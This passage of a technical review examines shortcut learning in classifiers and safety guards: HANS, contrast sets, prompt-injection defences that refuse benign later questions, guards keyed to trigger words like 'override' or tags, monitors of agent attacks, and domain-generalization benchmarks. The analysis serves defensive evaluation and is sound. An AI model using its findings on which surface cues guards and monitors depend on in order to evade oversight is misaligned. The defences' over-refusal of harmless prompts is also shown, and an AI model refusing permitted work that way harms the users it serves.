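BERT could probably already tell subjects from objects when it failed on examples that swapped them, because earlier work had found that it handles grammatical tasks that depend on this distinction. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS and no worse on MultiNLI. The original training data had done too little to teach BERT to use the distinction. But when the added examples included passive premises that did not entail the hypothesis and none that did, BERT misclassified every passive example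 in which the premise did entail the hypothesis, apparently because it had replaced one shortcut with another.

These results come from models from 2016 to 2018 and are weak evidence about current language models, which were trained on far more text. A high HANS score from a current model would also be hard to interpret, because the templates have been public since 2019 and may be in its training data. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) extends this kind of testing to large language models, using subtler cues based on word occurrence, style and concepts.

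### Contrast sets: small edits that change the answer

HANS can only detect reliance on rules that its designers thought of. Gardner et al. introduced contrast sets in 2020, which start from ordinary test examples. Someone who knows the task makes small edits to an example, usually changing the correct answer, and labels the results. For instance, changing "We ate spaghetti with forks" to "We ate spaghetti with meatballs" makes the last phrase describe the spaghetti instead of the eating. A model is consistent if it gets the original and its edited versions right.

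The 2020 study reported low consistency on sentences of this kind. In their later paper, Gardner and colleagues found that many of the verb and preposition pairs in those sentences occur much more often with one answer in the training data. They suggest that reliance on these pairs could explain the low consistency, though they did not test this.

They also checked whether edited examples contain cues of their own. In BoolQ, a set of paragraphs with yes-or-no questions, the edits to the questions changed the answer a little less than half the time, and almost no word in the edited questions was still significantly linked to the answer. In IMDb, a set of film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the edited reviews contained as many cues as the originals. A word that used to mark positive reviews and survives such an edit now marks negative ones. Scoring each original together with its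 edits is therefore safer than scoring the edits alone, because a model that relies on a surviving word will give both versions the same answer and get exactly one of them right.

Srikanth and Rudinger's rewritten premises also changed the correct answer and left the suspected cue in place. A paired edit instead changes the cue and leaves the correct answer the same, so a model that relies on the cue wrongly changes its answer. Tests of safety models have mostly used paired edits or approximated them with harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

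### Harmless prompts that look like attacks

In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested prompt-injection defences on harmless prompts only, so every refusal was a mistake. Two of the defences, StruQ and SecAlign, train a language model to resist injected instructions. The others are prompt guards, which screen text before it reaches the language model.

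Injected instructions usually come late in a prompt, after the legitimate request. Li and colleagues tested whether the trained defences had learned to reject whatever comes late by putting two unrelated questions from the same benchmark into one prompt. They counted a question as refused if they could not extract an answer to it from the model's reply. The table gives the percentage refused on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

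| Model | Defence | First question refused (%) | Second question refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | None | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3 | StruQ | 6.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama-3 | SecAlign | 3.5 | 34.0 |
| Mistral | None | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4 | 62.2 |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1 | 89.6 |

Llama-3 with StruQ refused 90% of the second questions, against 4% for the undefended model. It isn't entirely clear from the paper whether the undefended models saw the questions in pairs or one at a time, so it is safer to compare the two questions within a defended model's prompt, where the gap in refusals is about as large. In a further test with five questions per prompt, undefended Mistral answered at a steady rate at every position, while Mistral with StruQ answered far fewer from the second question on.

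Part of the Llama-3 result may be intended behaviour. StruQ trains a model to follow instructions in one field of a prompt and to treat another field as data. In the Llama-3 prompts, the second question was under a separate "input" header, so a model that declined to answer it may have been treating it as data. This can't explain the Mistral figures, which are better evidence that the defences rely on position, because both questions were in the same field there.

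Li and colleagues tested the effect of trigger words using 113 harmless prompts, each containing three words common in attacks, such as "override". They compared how often each guard flagged these prompts with how often it flagged ordinary harmless ones. They then deleted the trigger words and ran the guards again.

| Prompt guard | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged (%) | Prompts with trigger words flagged (%) | Same prompts without those words (%) |
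|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8 | 53.9 | 23.8 |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1 | 58.5 | 47.7 |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4 | 11.5 | 1.7 |
| FMOPS | 65.3 | 86.7 | 78.7 |
| Deepset | 65.9 | 87.6 | 86.7 |

According to the paper's abstract, a single trigger word raises false refusals by up to 50%. That figure appears to be LakeraGuard's 49-point gap between the first two columns, but those columns contain different prompts, and each prompt in the second has three trigger words. The last two columns compare the same prompts with and without the words, so they give a better estimate of the words' effect, which is 30 points for ProtectAIv2 but only 11 for LakeraGuard. Most of LakeraGuard's gap therefore comes from something else in the prompts. Deepset flags most harmless prompts with or without the words. Among the language models with trained defences, Llama-3 with SecAlign had the largest gap between the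 two sets of prompts, about 16 points, while Mistral with SecAlign flagged none of the 113.

Finally, they tested whether the trained defences do worse on topics missing from their training data. Average accuracy on three benchmarks of science, general knowledge and mathematics fell from 31.6% to 12.8% for Llama-3 with StruQ, and from 23.3% to 10.1% for Mistral with SecAlign. But the test included no topics from the training data for comparison, and the training may have made the models worse at answering questions of any kind. The results are therefore weak evidence that the models use topic as a cue.

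### Keywords in safeguards and probes

Guards that screen users' requests for harmful intent can learn similar shortcuts from synthetic training data. *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2025) examines the data used to train WildGuard, one such guard. In this data, safe prompts tend to be questions and harmful ones commands. The five strongest markers of the safe label are the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can".

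They then strung words associated with the harmful label into meaningless lists, which a guard should accept. WildGuard and NemoGuard, another guard, generally rejected more of these lists as the number of such words grew, and rejected them more often than lists of random words. Adding words associated with the safe label to harmful prompts let more of those prompts through, especially past NemoGuard.

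To reduce the keywords' influence, Tasawong and colleagues shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys most of its meaning but keeps its keywords. They ran WildGuard on the shuffled version and subtracted part of the resulting score from the original prompt's score. With the full correction for words associated with the harmful label, average precision rose from 69.2% to 75.0%, but recall fell from 93.6% to 86.3%. The keywords had therefore helped WildGuard catch some harmful prompts that it missed after the correction.

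A probe is a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activity instead of its words. Probes trained to detect harmful prompts are often nearly perfect on familiar data but fail on other datasets (covered in a later section). To find out what such probes had learned, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each harmful prompt and keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts, depending on the model and the dataset. After GPT-4o had also paraphrased the prompts, the probes correctly classified between 83% and 100% of them as harmless in the cases tested.

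This suggests that the probes relied heavily on phrasing. However, some of the edited prompts may have read more like garbled harmful requests than ordinary harmless ones, because Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to use words that resemble the harmful ones. One of their examples changes "launder money" to "lauder clothes". They also found that the underlying language models classified at least 96% of the original prompts correctly when asked directly, and they conclude that the models understand harmfulness but the probes fail to use this understanding. But they report the direct questions only for the original prompts, where the phrasing also indicates the answer, so asking about the edited prompts would have been a fairer test.

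### From association to paired edits in agent records

The strongest evidence on guards that judge agents' actions comes from Demirkiran and Ernstberger's audit. After finding that simple cues predict the labels, they checked whether the guards' verdicts correlate with those cues, then changed the cues to see whether the verdicts changed.

Existing records can sometimes rule out a simple form of reliance. LinuxArena contains records of agents working in live software environments. In a public sample, attacks tend to use shorter commands than honest work, and command length alone separates the two with an AUC of 0.91. In the part of the sample scored by a monitor, people wrote the attacks and a language model produced the honest records, which may partly explain the difference in length. The source of a record therefore fully determines its label there, as it did in the COVID-19 data. The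 monitor, based on Claude Opus 4.6, could have relied on the difference in length. But when Demirkiran and Ernstberger compared records with commands of similar length, its scores still separated attacks from honest work with an AUC of 0.90, against 0.61 for length. The monitor was therefore not just ranking records by length, though it may have used other cues.

The most prominent cue in the AgentDojo steps is the pair of "INFORMATION" tags around injected text. To see which guards might be reacting to the tags, one test took the steps labeled safe and compared how often each guard blocked those with tags in the history and those without.

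| Guard | Safe steps with tags blocked (%) | Safe steps without tags blocked (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.5 | 0.4 | 74.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11.2 | 0.7 | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9 | 0.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.3 | 1.1 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 3.7 |
| TS-Guard | 9.7 | 6.0 | 3.6 |

All of these except TS-Guard are general-purpose language models prompted to assess each step. Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, blocked almost three quarters of the safe steps that had tags and almost none of the safe steps without them, which made it the best candidate for a paired test.

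For that test, Demirkiran and Ernstberger selected 64 steps with tags in their history, eight safe and eight unsafe from each of AgentDojo's four environments. They fixed the selection before running any guard on edited text. Each step then appeared in five versions:

- the original;
- a version with the tag reworded from "INFORMATION" to "UNTRUSTED_EXTERNAL_CONTENT", and the enclosed text unchanged;
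- a version with each tool's name replaced by a meaningless code, but with its description and arguments kept;
- a version with both changes;
- a placebo, which changed only the spacing and line breaks of the data format.

The placebo is necessary because a language model may react to any change in its input, however trivial. Hosted models can also give different answers to identical inputs, even at settings meant to prevent this. Haiku therefore judged every version three times, for a total of 960 calls, with the versions mixed together so that a gradual change in the service wouldn't affect one version more than another. The effect of an edit is the average change in the probability of a block:

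Δ = (1/n) × Σ [ P(block | edited step) − P(block | original step) ]

where n is the number of steps and the share of the three calls that ended in a block estimates each probability.

| Edit | Change over all 64 steps (95% range) | Change over the 32 safe steps | Steps blocked less / more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag reworded | −8.33 (−15.05 to −2.49) | −16.67 | 6 / 0 |
| Tools renamed | +11.46 (+2.69 to +20.59) | +22.92 | 2 / 9 |
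| Both | −2.60 (−8.99 to +2.99) | −5.21 | 5 / 2 |
| Placebo | −1.56 (−6.78 to +2.78) | −3.13 | 2 / 2 |

The changes are in percentage points. Haiku blocked every unsafe step in every version, so all of the changes are on safe steps, and the change across all steps is always half the change on safe ones. Haiku blocked about 53% of the safe steps in the original version, 36% with the reworded tag and 76% with the renamed tools. Its measured accuracy was 73%, 82% and 62%, respectively. A benchmark maker's choice of tag or naming scheme could therefore move this guard's score by 20 points, even though the actions were the same.

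OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, tested in the same way, showed almost no effect. The effect was 0.00 points for the tag and +1.04 for the tool names, and the placebo's effect was also +1.04. A compressed copy of TS-Guard, which always gives the same answer to the same input, changed its verdict on three of the 64 steps when the tag was reworded. Only Haiku, as configured in this test, showed large effects, and there is no sign that guards in general do.

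#### Why the 74-point gap overstated the effect

Haiku's 74-point gap is for safe steps, so the comparable figure from the paired test is the 16.67-point change on safe steps, not the 8.33-point change over all steps. The gap is still more than four times as large as that change. Luna had a 10.5-point gap, but the paired test showed no measurable effect on Luna.

The gap is so much larger because steps with and without tags differ in many other ways. In a tagged step, the agent has just read an attacker's instructions, and the request, history and arguments are different too. Haiku may have blocked these steps because of the instructions, which remain in the text after the tag is reworded. Blocking a safe step for that reason would still be a mistake, but a different one from reacting to the word "INFORMATION". LakeraGuard's results had the same pattern. They differed greatly between two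 sets of prompts but changed much less when only the suspected words were removed.

The paired test doesn't measure Haiku's full reliance on the tags either, because the edit rewords them instead of removing them. The new wording states more plainly that the text comes from an untrusted source. If Haiku had been using the tags as a warning about the source, we would expect it to block at least as often after the change, but it blocked less. It may have been responding to the original word, or it may have treated the new label as evidence that the system was already handling the text cautiously. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

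Renaming the tools raises a similar problem. A name such as "send_money" contains information about what an action does, so a guard that rates the action as more suspicious when a meaningless code replaces the name may be responding sensibly to missing information. Demirkiran and Ernstberger therefore claim only that Haiku is sensitive to these particular edits, not that it relies on spurious cues. To support the stronger claim, they would have needed people to confirm, without knowing which version they were reading, that each edit left the correct verdict unchanged, and no one did this.

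The sample is also too small and too selective to support general estimates. The whole effect of rewording the tag comes from six steps, none in the banking environment. The 64 steps are not a random sample of AgentDojo, and Haiku was chosen because its gap was the largest of the seven, so its result can't be used to estimate how common such sensitivity is. No edit led Haiku to let an unsafe action through, which is reassuring, but there were only 32 unsafe steps. Even in a random sample of that size, zero misses would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 9%.

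## Held-out domains and the gains that disappeared

A paired edit tests one suspected cue at a time. Researchers can look for unsuspected cues by testing a model on a domain absent from its training data. If the model relies on a cue that holds only in the training domains, its accuracy should fall. In the 2010s, dozens of papers on image recognition proposed training methods to reduce this fall. When researchers carefully compared these methods with ordinary training in 2020, nearly all of the reported advantage disappeared, and accuracy still fell on new domains.

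### Domain generalization as a formal problem

Suppose the training data come from n domains. Each domain d has its own distribution P_d over inputs x and labels y, and R_d(f) is the risk of a classifier f on examples drawn from P_d.

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools the examples from all n domains and looks for the classifier with the lowest average loss over the pool. If every domain supplies the same number of examples, ERM minimizes an estimate of the average of R_1 to R_n. Domain generalization aims instead for a low risk R_n+1 in a further domain from which the developer has no examples, not even unlabeled ones.

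Nothing in this definition connects the new domain to the old ones. As Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, point out, every method must therefore assume that something stays the same across domains, and nobody can test that assumption in advance. A common choice is to treat the domains themselves as random draws from a larger population of domains. On this assumption, Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, derive an upper limit on the average risk in new domains. One of its terms depends only on the number of training domains:

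3 × √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

The limit holds with a probability of at least 1 − 2δ. With δ = 0.05, this term is 0.24 for 300 training domains and 2.35 for three. The loss in the proof can't exceed 1, so with three domains the limit guarantees nothing, however many examples each domain contains. Holding out one of AgentDojo's four environments leaves three for training. Limits of this kind are very pessimistic, so a model trained on three domains may still do well on a fourth. But the formula shows why more data from the same domains is a poor substitute for more domains.

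### Leave-one-domain-out evaluation

PACS, a popular dataset for this research, has pictures of the same kinds of object in four styles: photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Each style is a domain. A leave-one-domain-out evaluation works as follows.

1. Set one domain aside, such as the sketches, and pool the other three.
2. Train several models on the pool, each with different settings, such as the size of the training steps.
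3. Choose one of these models without looking at the sketches.
4. Score the chosen model on the sketches.
5. Repeat the procedure for each of the other domains and average the four scores.

When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did this with ERM, it scored 79.1% on the sketches, 78.0% on the cartoons, 88.1% on the paintings and 97.8% on the photographs, for an average of 85.7% and a range of about 20 points. The photograph score was probably highest because the network had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

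The third step is the easiest to get wrong. The test domain may differ from all the others, so no data available at that step is sure to identify the best model for it. A researcher who has the test labels may also be tempted to use them to choose.

### The DomainBed comparison

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a testbed, DomainBed, to compare nine training methods on seven image datasets under the same conditions. Two of the datasets contain handwritten digits, rotated by different angles in one and colored in the other. In PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet, the domains differ in style. VLCS combines four of the photo collections that Torralba and Efros had compared, and Terra Incognita contains Beery and colleagues' camera-trap pictures, with camera sites as domains.

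ERM was one of the nine methods. The other eight use the domain labels in some way to prepare the model for a new domain:

- CORAL penalizes the network when the mean and covariance of its internal features differ between domains, and MMD penalizes a broader measure of the same difference.
- DANN trains a second network to guess the domain from those features and trains the first to make this impossible. C-DANN does the same within each class.
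- Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features for which the same final classifier is the best one in every domain.
- Group DRO gives more weight to the domains with the largest errors.
- Mixup trains on blends of images from two domains, and MLDG rehearses the move to an unfamiliar domain during training.

On each dataset, all nine methods used the same type of network, the same random changes to the training images and 20 random choices of settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. They chose among each method's 20 models in three ways. The first used validation images from the training domains. The second was leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, which holds out each training domain in turn and picks the settings that do best on the held-out domains, without using the test domain. The third used validation images from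 the test domain. They included it for comparison and do not regard it as valid, since a real user would not have those images.

The table gives the average accuracy on the test domains over all seven datasets, in percent.

| Method | Chosen on training domains | Chosen by cross-validation over training domains | Chosen on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
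| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |
| Mixup | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 |
| MLDG | 66.8 | 64.2 | 69.1 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| C-DANN | 66.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 |

No method beat ERM's average across datasets by a full point in any column. On individual datasets, some method usually beat ERM, but it was rarely the same one. When models were chosen on the training domains, the largest leads over ERM were 2.1 points for MMD on the camera traps, 1.5 for Mixup on Office-Home and 1.3 for DANN on VLCS. Picking the best method for each dataset after seeing these results would again mean using the test domain to choose.

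How the researchers selected the model mattered more than how they trained it. ERM's average ranges from 63.8% to 68.9% depending on the selection method. Much of that range comes from the colored digits, and without them the average ranges only from 68.7% to 70.7%.

### How the earlier gains arose

The best published average on PACS had risen from 69.2% in 2017 to 84.5% in 2019, and each paper along the way presented a new method for domain generalization. ERM averaged 85.7%, higher than any of those methods. It also beat the best published results on the rotated digits, VLCS and Office-Home by 0.8 to 2 points.

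Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect four causes for the strength of their ERM baseline: a larger network than most earlier papers used, stronger random changes to the training images, careful tuning and, on the rotated digits, more of the available data. If a researcher tunes a new method for weeks and compares it with an old ERM score from a smaller network, the method will appear to help even if it does nothing. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz didn't reconstruct the earlier experiments, so they can't divide each reported gain among these causes. They also say their result doesn't refute the earlier work, because some of the competing methods might outperform ERM with the same improvements. The eight methods they tested had those improvements and did not outperform ERM.

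Many earlier papers also did not say how they chose their settings, so they may have chosen them using the test domain. Doing so can raise a score in two ways, one of which is luck.

In an invented case, a researcher saves five checkpoints (copies of the model at different stages of training) from ordinary training and five from a new method. All ten have a true accuracy of 70% on images from the test domain, but the test set is small, so their measured scores differ by chance.

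| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (%) | 71 | 68 | 72 | 70 | 69 | 70 |
| New method (%) | 68 | 71 | 70 | 72 | 69 | 70 |

The researcher reports the last checkpoint from ordinary training, which scored 69%, but reports the new method's best checkpoint on the test domain, which scored 72%. The paper claims a gain of three percentage points, but both models would score about 70% on fresh images from the same domain.

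This gain grows with the number of checkpoints or settings a researcher tries. If the chance variation follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of five independent scores is on average 1.7 points above the true accuracy, and the best of 20 is 2.8 points above. Checkpoints from one training run resemble each other, so the real inflation is usually smaller. But the differences between methods were also small, with the top four published averages on PACS within 1.4 points of each other.

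The other way is to tailor the model to the test domain. DomainBed used separate test-domain images for choosing a model and for scoring it, so luck with particular images shouldn't carry over. ERM's average still rose by 1.9 points when models were chosen using the test domain, which suggests that the settings chosen this way suited the domain better.

The colored digits show how much difference this can make. The task is to sort digits into two classes. A digit's shape gives the correct label only 75% of the time, because the dataset's makers flipped a quarter of the labels. Its color agrees with the label 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in the last. When the last domain is held out, color predicts the label better than shape does in both training domains, but a model that relies on color will be right only 10% of the time in the held-out domain. The table gives the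 accuracy in that domain.

| How the model was chosen | ERM (%) | IRM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| On training domains | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| By cross-validation over training domains | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| On the test domain | 30.0 | 65.2 |

With the right settings, IRM mostly learns to ignore color. But a model that ignores color can score no more than about 75% on validation images where color predicts the label correctly 85% of the time, so anyone who selects models by their accuracy on those images will discard it. Cross-validation doesn't help, because color predicts the same label in both training domains. If both models were chosen on the test domain, a paper could report a 35-point gain for IRM, but a user without labels from the new domain would get none of it.

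### Accuracy still falls in new domains

In DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that the apparent advantage of special domain-generalization methods over ordinary training disappeared. This finding is separate from how far accuracy falls when a model moves to a new domain. DomainBed's main results don't measure that drop because they include no scores from familiar domains.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) measured how much performance falls between familiar and new domains on ten datasets from real applications. One has 203,029 camera-trap photographs from 323 cameras. Another, Camelyon17, has 455,954 tissue images from five hospitals, which the model must classify as tumor or normal. The table gives ERM's scores in familiar and new domains, and the scores of three specialized methods in new domains.

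| Dataset and measure | ERM, familiar | ERM, new | CORAL, new | IRM, new | Group DRO, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera traps (macro F1) | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 (accuracy, %) | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the individual species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. ERM lost 16 points at new cameras and almost 23 at a new hospital. The hospital results had standard deviations of 5 to 6 points across training runs, much less than the loss. CORAL did slightly better than ERM at new cameras, but the other five results for special methods were worse than ERM's.

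As with Geva and colleagues' held-out writers, a lower score could also mean that the new domain is harder. Koh and colleagues checked for this on a dataset of wheat photographs, where the task is to find the heads of wheat, which is harder in densely planted fields. ERM scored 49.6% on new domains when trained only on other domains, and 63.3% when images from the new domains replaced part of the training set. Difficulty alone therefore can't explain most of the loss.

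The main results for the two datasets in the table didn't get this treatment. This hardly matters for the camera traps, because Koh and colleagues randomly split a large number of cameras between training and testing. But the slides came from only five hospitals, and those from the test hospital might be harder to read, so the 23-point figure is a less certain estimate of the harm done by the change of domain.

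We also can't use WILDS to estimate how often accuracy falls when the domain changes, because Koh and colleagues kept only datasets on which it fell substantially. They describe others on which it did not, including one for recognizing objects from a car in different places. On records of New York police stops, a model predicted much worse for some racial groups and locations than for others. But training on those groups or locations alone didn't improve the predictions, so the change of domain didn't cause the gap.

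#### A small gap is not the goal

Special methods may fail on WILDS because they do worse in familiar domains. In *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk*, Sener and Koltun (2023) reanalyzed the published scores and found that CORAL had a smaller gap than ERM between familiar and new domains on seven of nine datasets, but scored lower than ERM in the new domains on seven of nine. CORAL had narrowed the gap mainly by doing worse in the familiar domains. Similarly, a guard that labels every action unsafe would have no gap, because its balanced accuracy is 0.5 everywhere.

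To fix this, they apply a method's penalty only as far as it doesn't raise the error on the training domains, and they report significant improvements on WILDS. They acknowledge that this can't work when the training domains contain a strong misleading cue, because a model has to give up some accuracy on those domains to ignore the cue. The colored digits are such a case, and agent safety data containing a generator's stock phrases could be another.

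#### Which data should choose the model

Researchers still disagree about how to choose a model when they can't use the test domain. In DomainBed, validation images from the training domains led to better choices than leave-one-domain-out cross-validation. Li and colleagues argue for using held-out domains instead, because scores on new images from familiar domains overestimate performance on unfamiliar ones. They calculate that a model needs to be simpler to do well in new domains than in old ones, and they think DomainBed's search over 20 random settings was too coarse to reveal this. When they used linear models, whose complexity they could control precisely, held-out domains led to better choices.

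Koh and colleagues also chose their models using separate held-out domains, which worked as well as or better than using familiar ones. They suggest that the number of domains may explain the difference from DomainBed. When a dataset has hundreds of cameras, a developer can set many aside for validation, and those will resemble the test cameras fairly closely. When it has only four styles of picture, a model's performance on held-out cartoons may not predict its performance on sketches well. Agent safety datasets with a handful of tool environments are closer to the second case.

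### When the ranking of models survives

A fall in accuracy matters less to someone choosing between models if the best model in the old domain is still the best in the new one. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* with about the mildest change possible. They made new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures, by repeating the original procedures with images from the same sources. Then they scored models from a decade of research on both the old and new sets.

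Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. AlexNet, an early neural network for the task, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% on ImageNet, and the best model on the original test fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. On CIFAR-10, a straight line describes the relation well:

new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

A model that scores 90% on the original test should therefore score about 79.4% on the new one, and a model that scores 95% should score about 87.9%, so a 5-point lead grows to 8.5 points.

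This result is also evidence about choosing models on test data, since researchers had tuned their models on these two test sets for almost ten years. If their progress had come from adapting to particular images, later models should have gained less on the new test sets than on the old ones, but they gained more. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to slightly harder images. They restored the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest new images.

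The result is compatible with the suspicion about earlier work on domain generalization because the gains differ in size. Picking the highest of 20 scores can add two or three points by chance, which could explain most of one domain-generalization method's lead over another, but not a rise from 56.5% to 82.9%.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that accuracy in old and new domains is also correlated under larger changes. The correlation was strong for satellite images and the camera traps in WILDS, across model architectures, hyperparameters, amounts of training data and lengths of training. It was weaker for some artificially corrupted images and for the hospital data in Camelyon17. Accuracy in the old domain is therefore a fair guide to which model will do best at new cameras, but a less reliable guide to which will do best at a new hospital.

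Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make models with higher accuracy in the old domain do worse in the new one. They prove that these conditions can make the error of linear models large in the new domain, and they find that shortcut features can contribute to the problem.

The colored-digit dataset has some wrong labels and lets models use color as a shortcut. A model that uses color does better in the training domains than one that ignores it, but far worse in the test domain. Similarly, of Zech and colleagues' five pneumonia networks, the one that scored highest at the hospitals used for training scored lowest in Indiana.

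Preserved rankings are thus reassuring mainly for datasets where the models differ in how well they do the task, since a ranking may not carry over if it reflects how much each model relies on a cue. A developer who picks a guard by its score on one agent safety dataset is assuming that the score reflects how well the guard does the task, often without having checked whether it reflects reliance on a cue.

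### Domains that the model may already have seen

Most of the networks in DomainBed were pretrained on ImageNet's photographs, so sketches and cartoons were nearly new to them. Many later methods start from CLIP, a type of model trained to match images with their captions, usually on 400 million or more pairs collected from the web. The web has many sketches and cartoons, so holding out the sketches in PACS no longer guarantees that the model hasn't seen any.

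*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways a test example can be familiar to a model. Sample contamination means that the training data contains a copy or near-copy of the example, while domain contamination means that it contains other examples from the same domain, such as a sketch of a dog when the test shows a sketch of a cat. An earlier study had removed near-copies of test images from CLIP's training data and found that CLIP still generalized well. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the remaining 187 million images were drawings, paintings and similar renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set.

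To test whether these images explain CLIP's performance, they labeled 19,000 web images by hand and trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions. They set the classifiers to be right 98% of the time on each class, which left most images unsorted. This gave them 57 million photographs from about 200 million web images. A CLIP model trained only on these photographs did noticeably worse on renditions than one trained on the full variety of web images. They conclude that web-scale training creates an illusion of generalization to new domains, since much of the success comes from having seen those domains in training.

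This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because they changed the training data and retrained the model. Someone who only wants CLIP to sort sketches has no reason to mind that it was trained on sketches, but the finding does count against using a sketch test to predict how CLIP will handle something the web doesn't contain. The same doubt applies to a guard built on a large language model. That model may have been trained on AgentDojo's public code and attack templates, so holding AgentDojo out of the guard's own training data would not guarantee that the benchmark is unseen.

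#### Keeping what the pretrained model knows

In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) measured how closely each test image resembled its nearest neighbor among the 400 million web images used to train a CLIP model. This resemblance only weakly predicted whether a model would classify the image correctly after further training.

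A better predictor was how well the pretrained model already matched the image to its correct label. CLIP turns an image and a text into lists of numbers, and the cosine similarity between the lists indicates how well the image and text match. Before any further training, Teterwak and colleagues calculated this similarity between each image and a text naming its label, such as "a photo of a dog". They discarded images below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and the few above 0.4, which often contained the label as written text. They divided the rest at 0.21 and compared methods on five of DomainBed's datasets. The table gives average percent accuracy in held-out domains.

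| Method | All images | Well-matched images | Poorly matched images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, no further training | 71.5 | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| ERM | 65.5 | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CORAL | 65.0 | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| MPA | 73.6 | 79.8 | 53.0 |
| CLIPood | 78.1 | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Trained on all domains, including the test domain | 86.8 | 91.0 | 75.8 |

On these figures, some special methods now outperform ERM. CLIPood beats it by 12.6 points, and even the pretrained model without further training beats it by 6. But CORAL, which tries to find what the training domains have in common, still does no better than ERM. CLIPood instead keeps the model close to its pretrained state, and MPA averages the model's parameters during training. The gains seem to come from preserving what the model learned in pretraining, which ordinary training partly destroys.

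Some of ERM's deficit may again come from tuning. The DomainBed comparison searched for the best settings for every method, but Teterwak and colleagues used the settings each method's developers had recommended. A gentler form of ordinary training might lose less of the pretrained model's knowledge, so the 12.6 points are probably an upper estimate of what the special method contributes.

They conclude that current methods exploit pretraining and fail to learn new features that carry over to other domains. CLIPood's drop from 84.7% to 57.1% overstates the evidence for this, because poorly matched images are harder for any model. These images often show the object small or among other things, and even the model trained on the test domain loses 15 points on them. CLIPood trails that model by 6.3 points on well-matched images and 18.7 on poorly matched ones.

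Much of this shortfall comes from one dataset, the camera traps. Without it, CLIPood's average on well-matched images is within half a point of the average for the model trained on the test domain, and on poorly matched images it is about 7.6 points behind. On the camera traps, CLIPood scores 63.5% on well-matched images, against 93.4% for the other model, and 19.9% against 83.2% on poorly matched ones. Web-scale pretraining has brought models close to the best achievable accuracy on most pictures of familiar objects in different styles, but they still lose a lot of accuracy on images from a new desert camera.

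## Holding out whole datasets in agent safety detection

The closest counterpart to these tests in agent safety treats each dataset as a domain. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on public datasets to detect malicious prompts, then tested them on datasets left out of training. A few of the prompts imitate an agent's tool use, but the classifiers only judge text, so the results are about guards, not how agents behave.

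### How far the scores fell

The collection has 105,034 prompts from 18 datasets, and 47% are malicious. Some malicious prompts ask for harmful content directly, while others are jailbreaks, which use role play or similar tricks to get around a model's safety training. Others are injections hidden in emails, code or tool outputs, or attempts to extract a secret password. The harmless prompts include emails from the company Enron and everyday requests to chatbots. Fomin merged one small dataset into another with the same password task, which left 17 to hold out.

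Each classifier is a linear probe that takes as input a language model's internal activity at the end of the user's message. For Llama-3.1-8B, this activity is a list of 4,096 numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability that the prompt is malicious.

Ordinary five-fold cross-validation shuffles all the prompts, trains on four fifths of them, tests on the rest and repeats this until it has tested on every prompt. Every dataset therefore supplies both training and test prompts. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation holds out each dataset in turn and trains on the other 16. The table compares the results for four language models.

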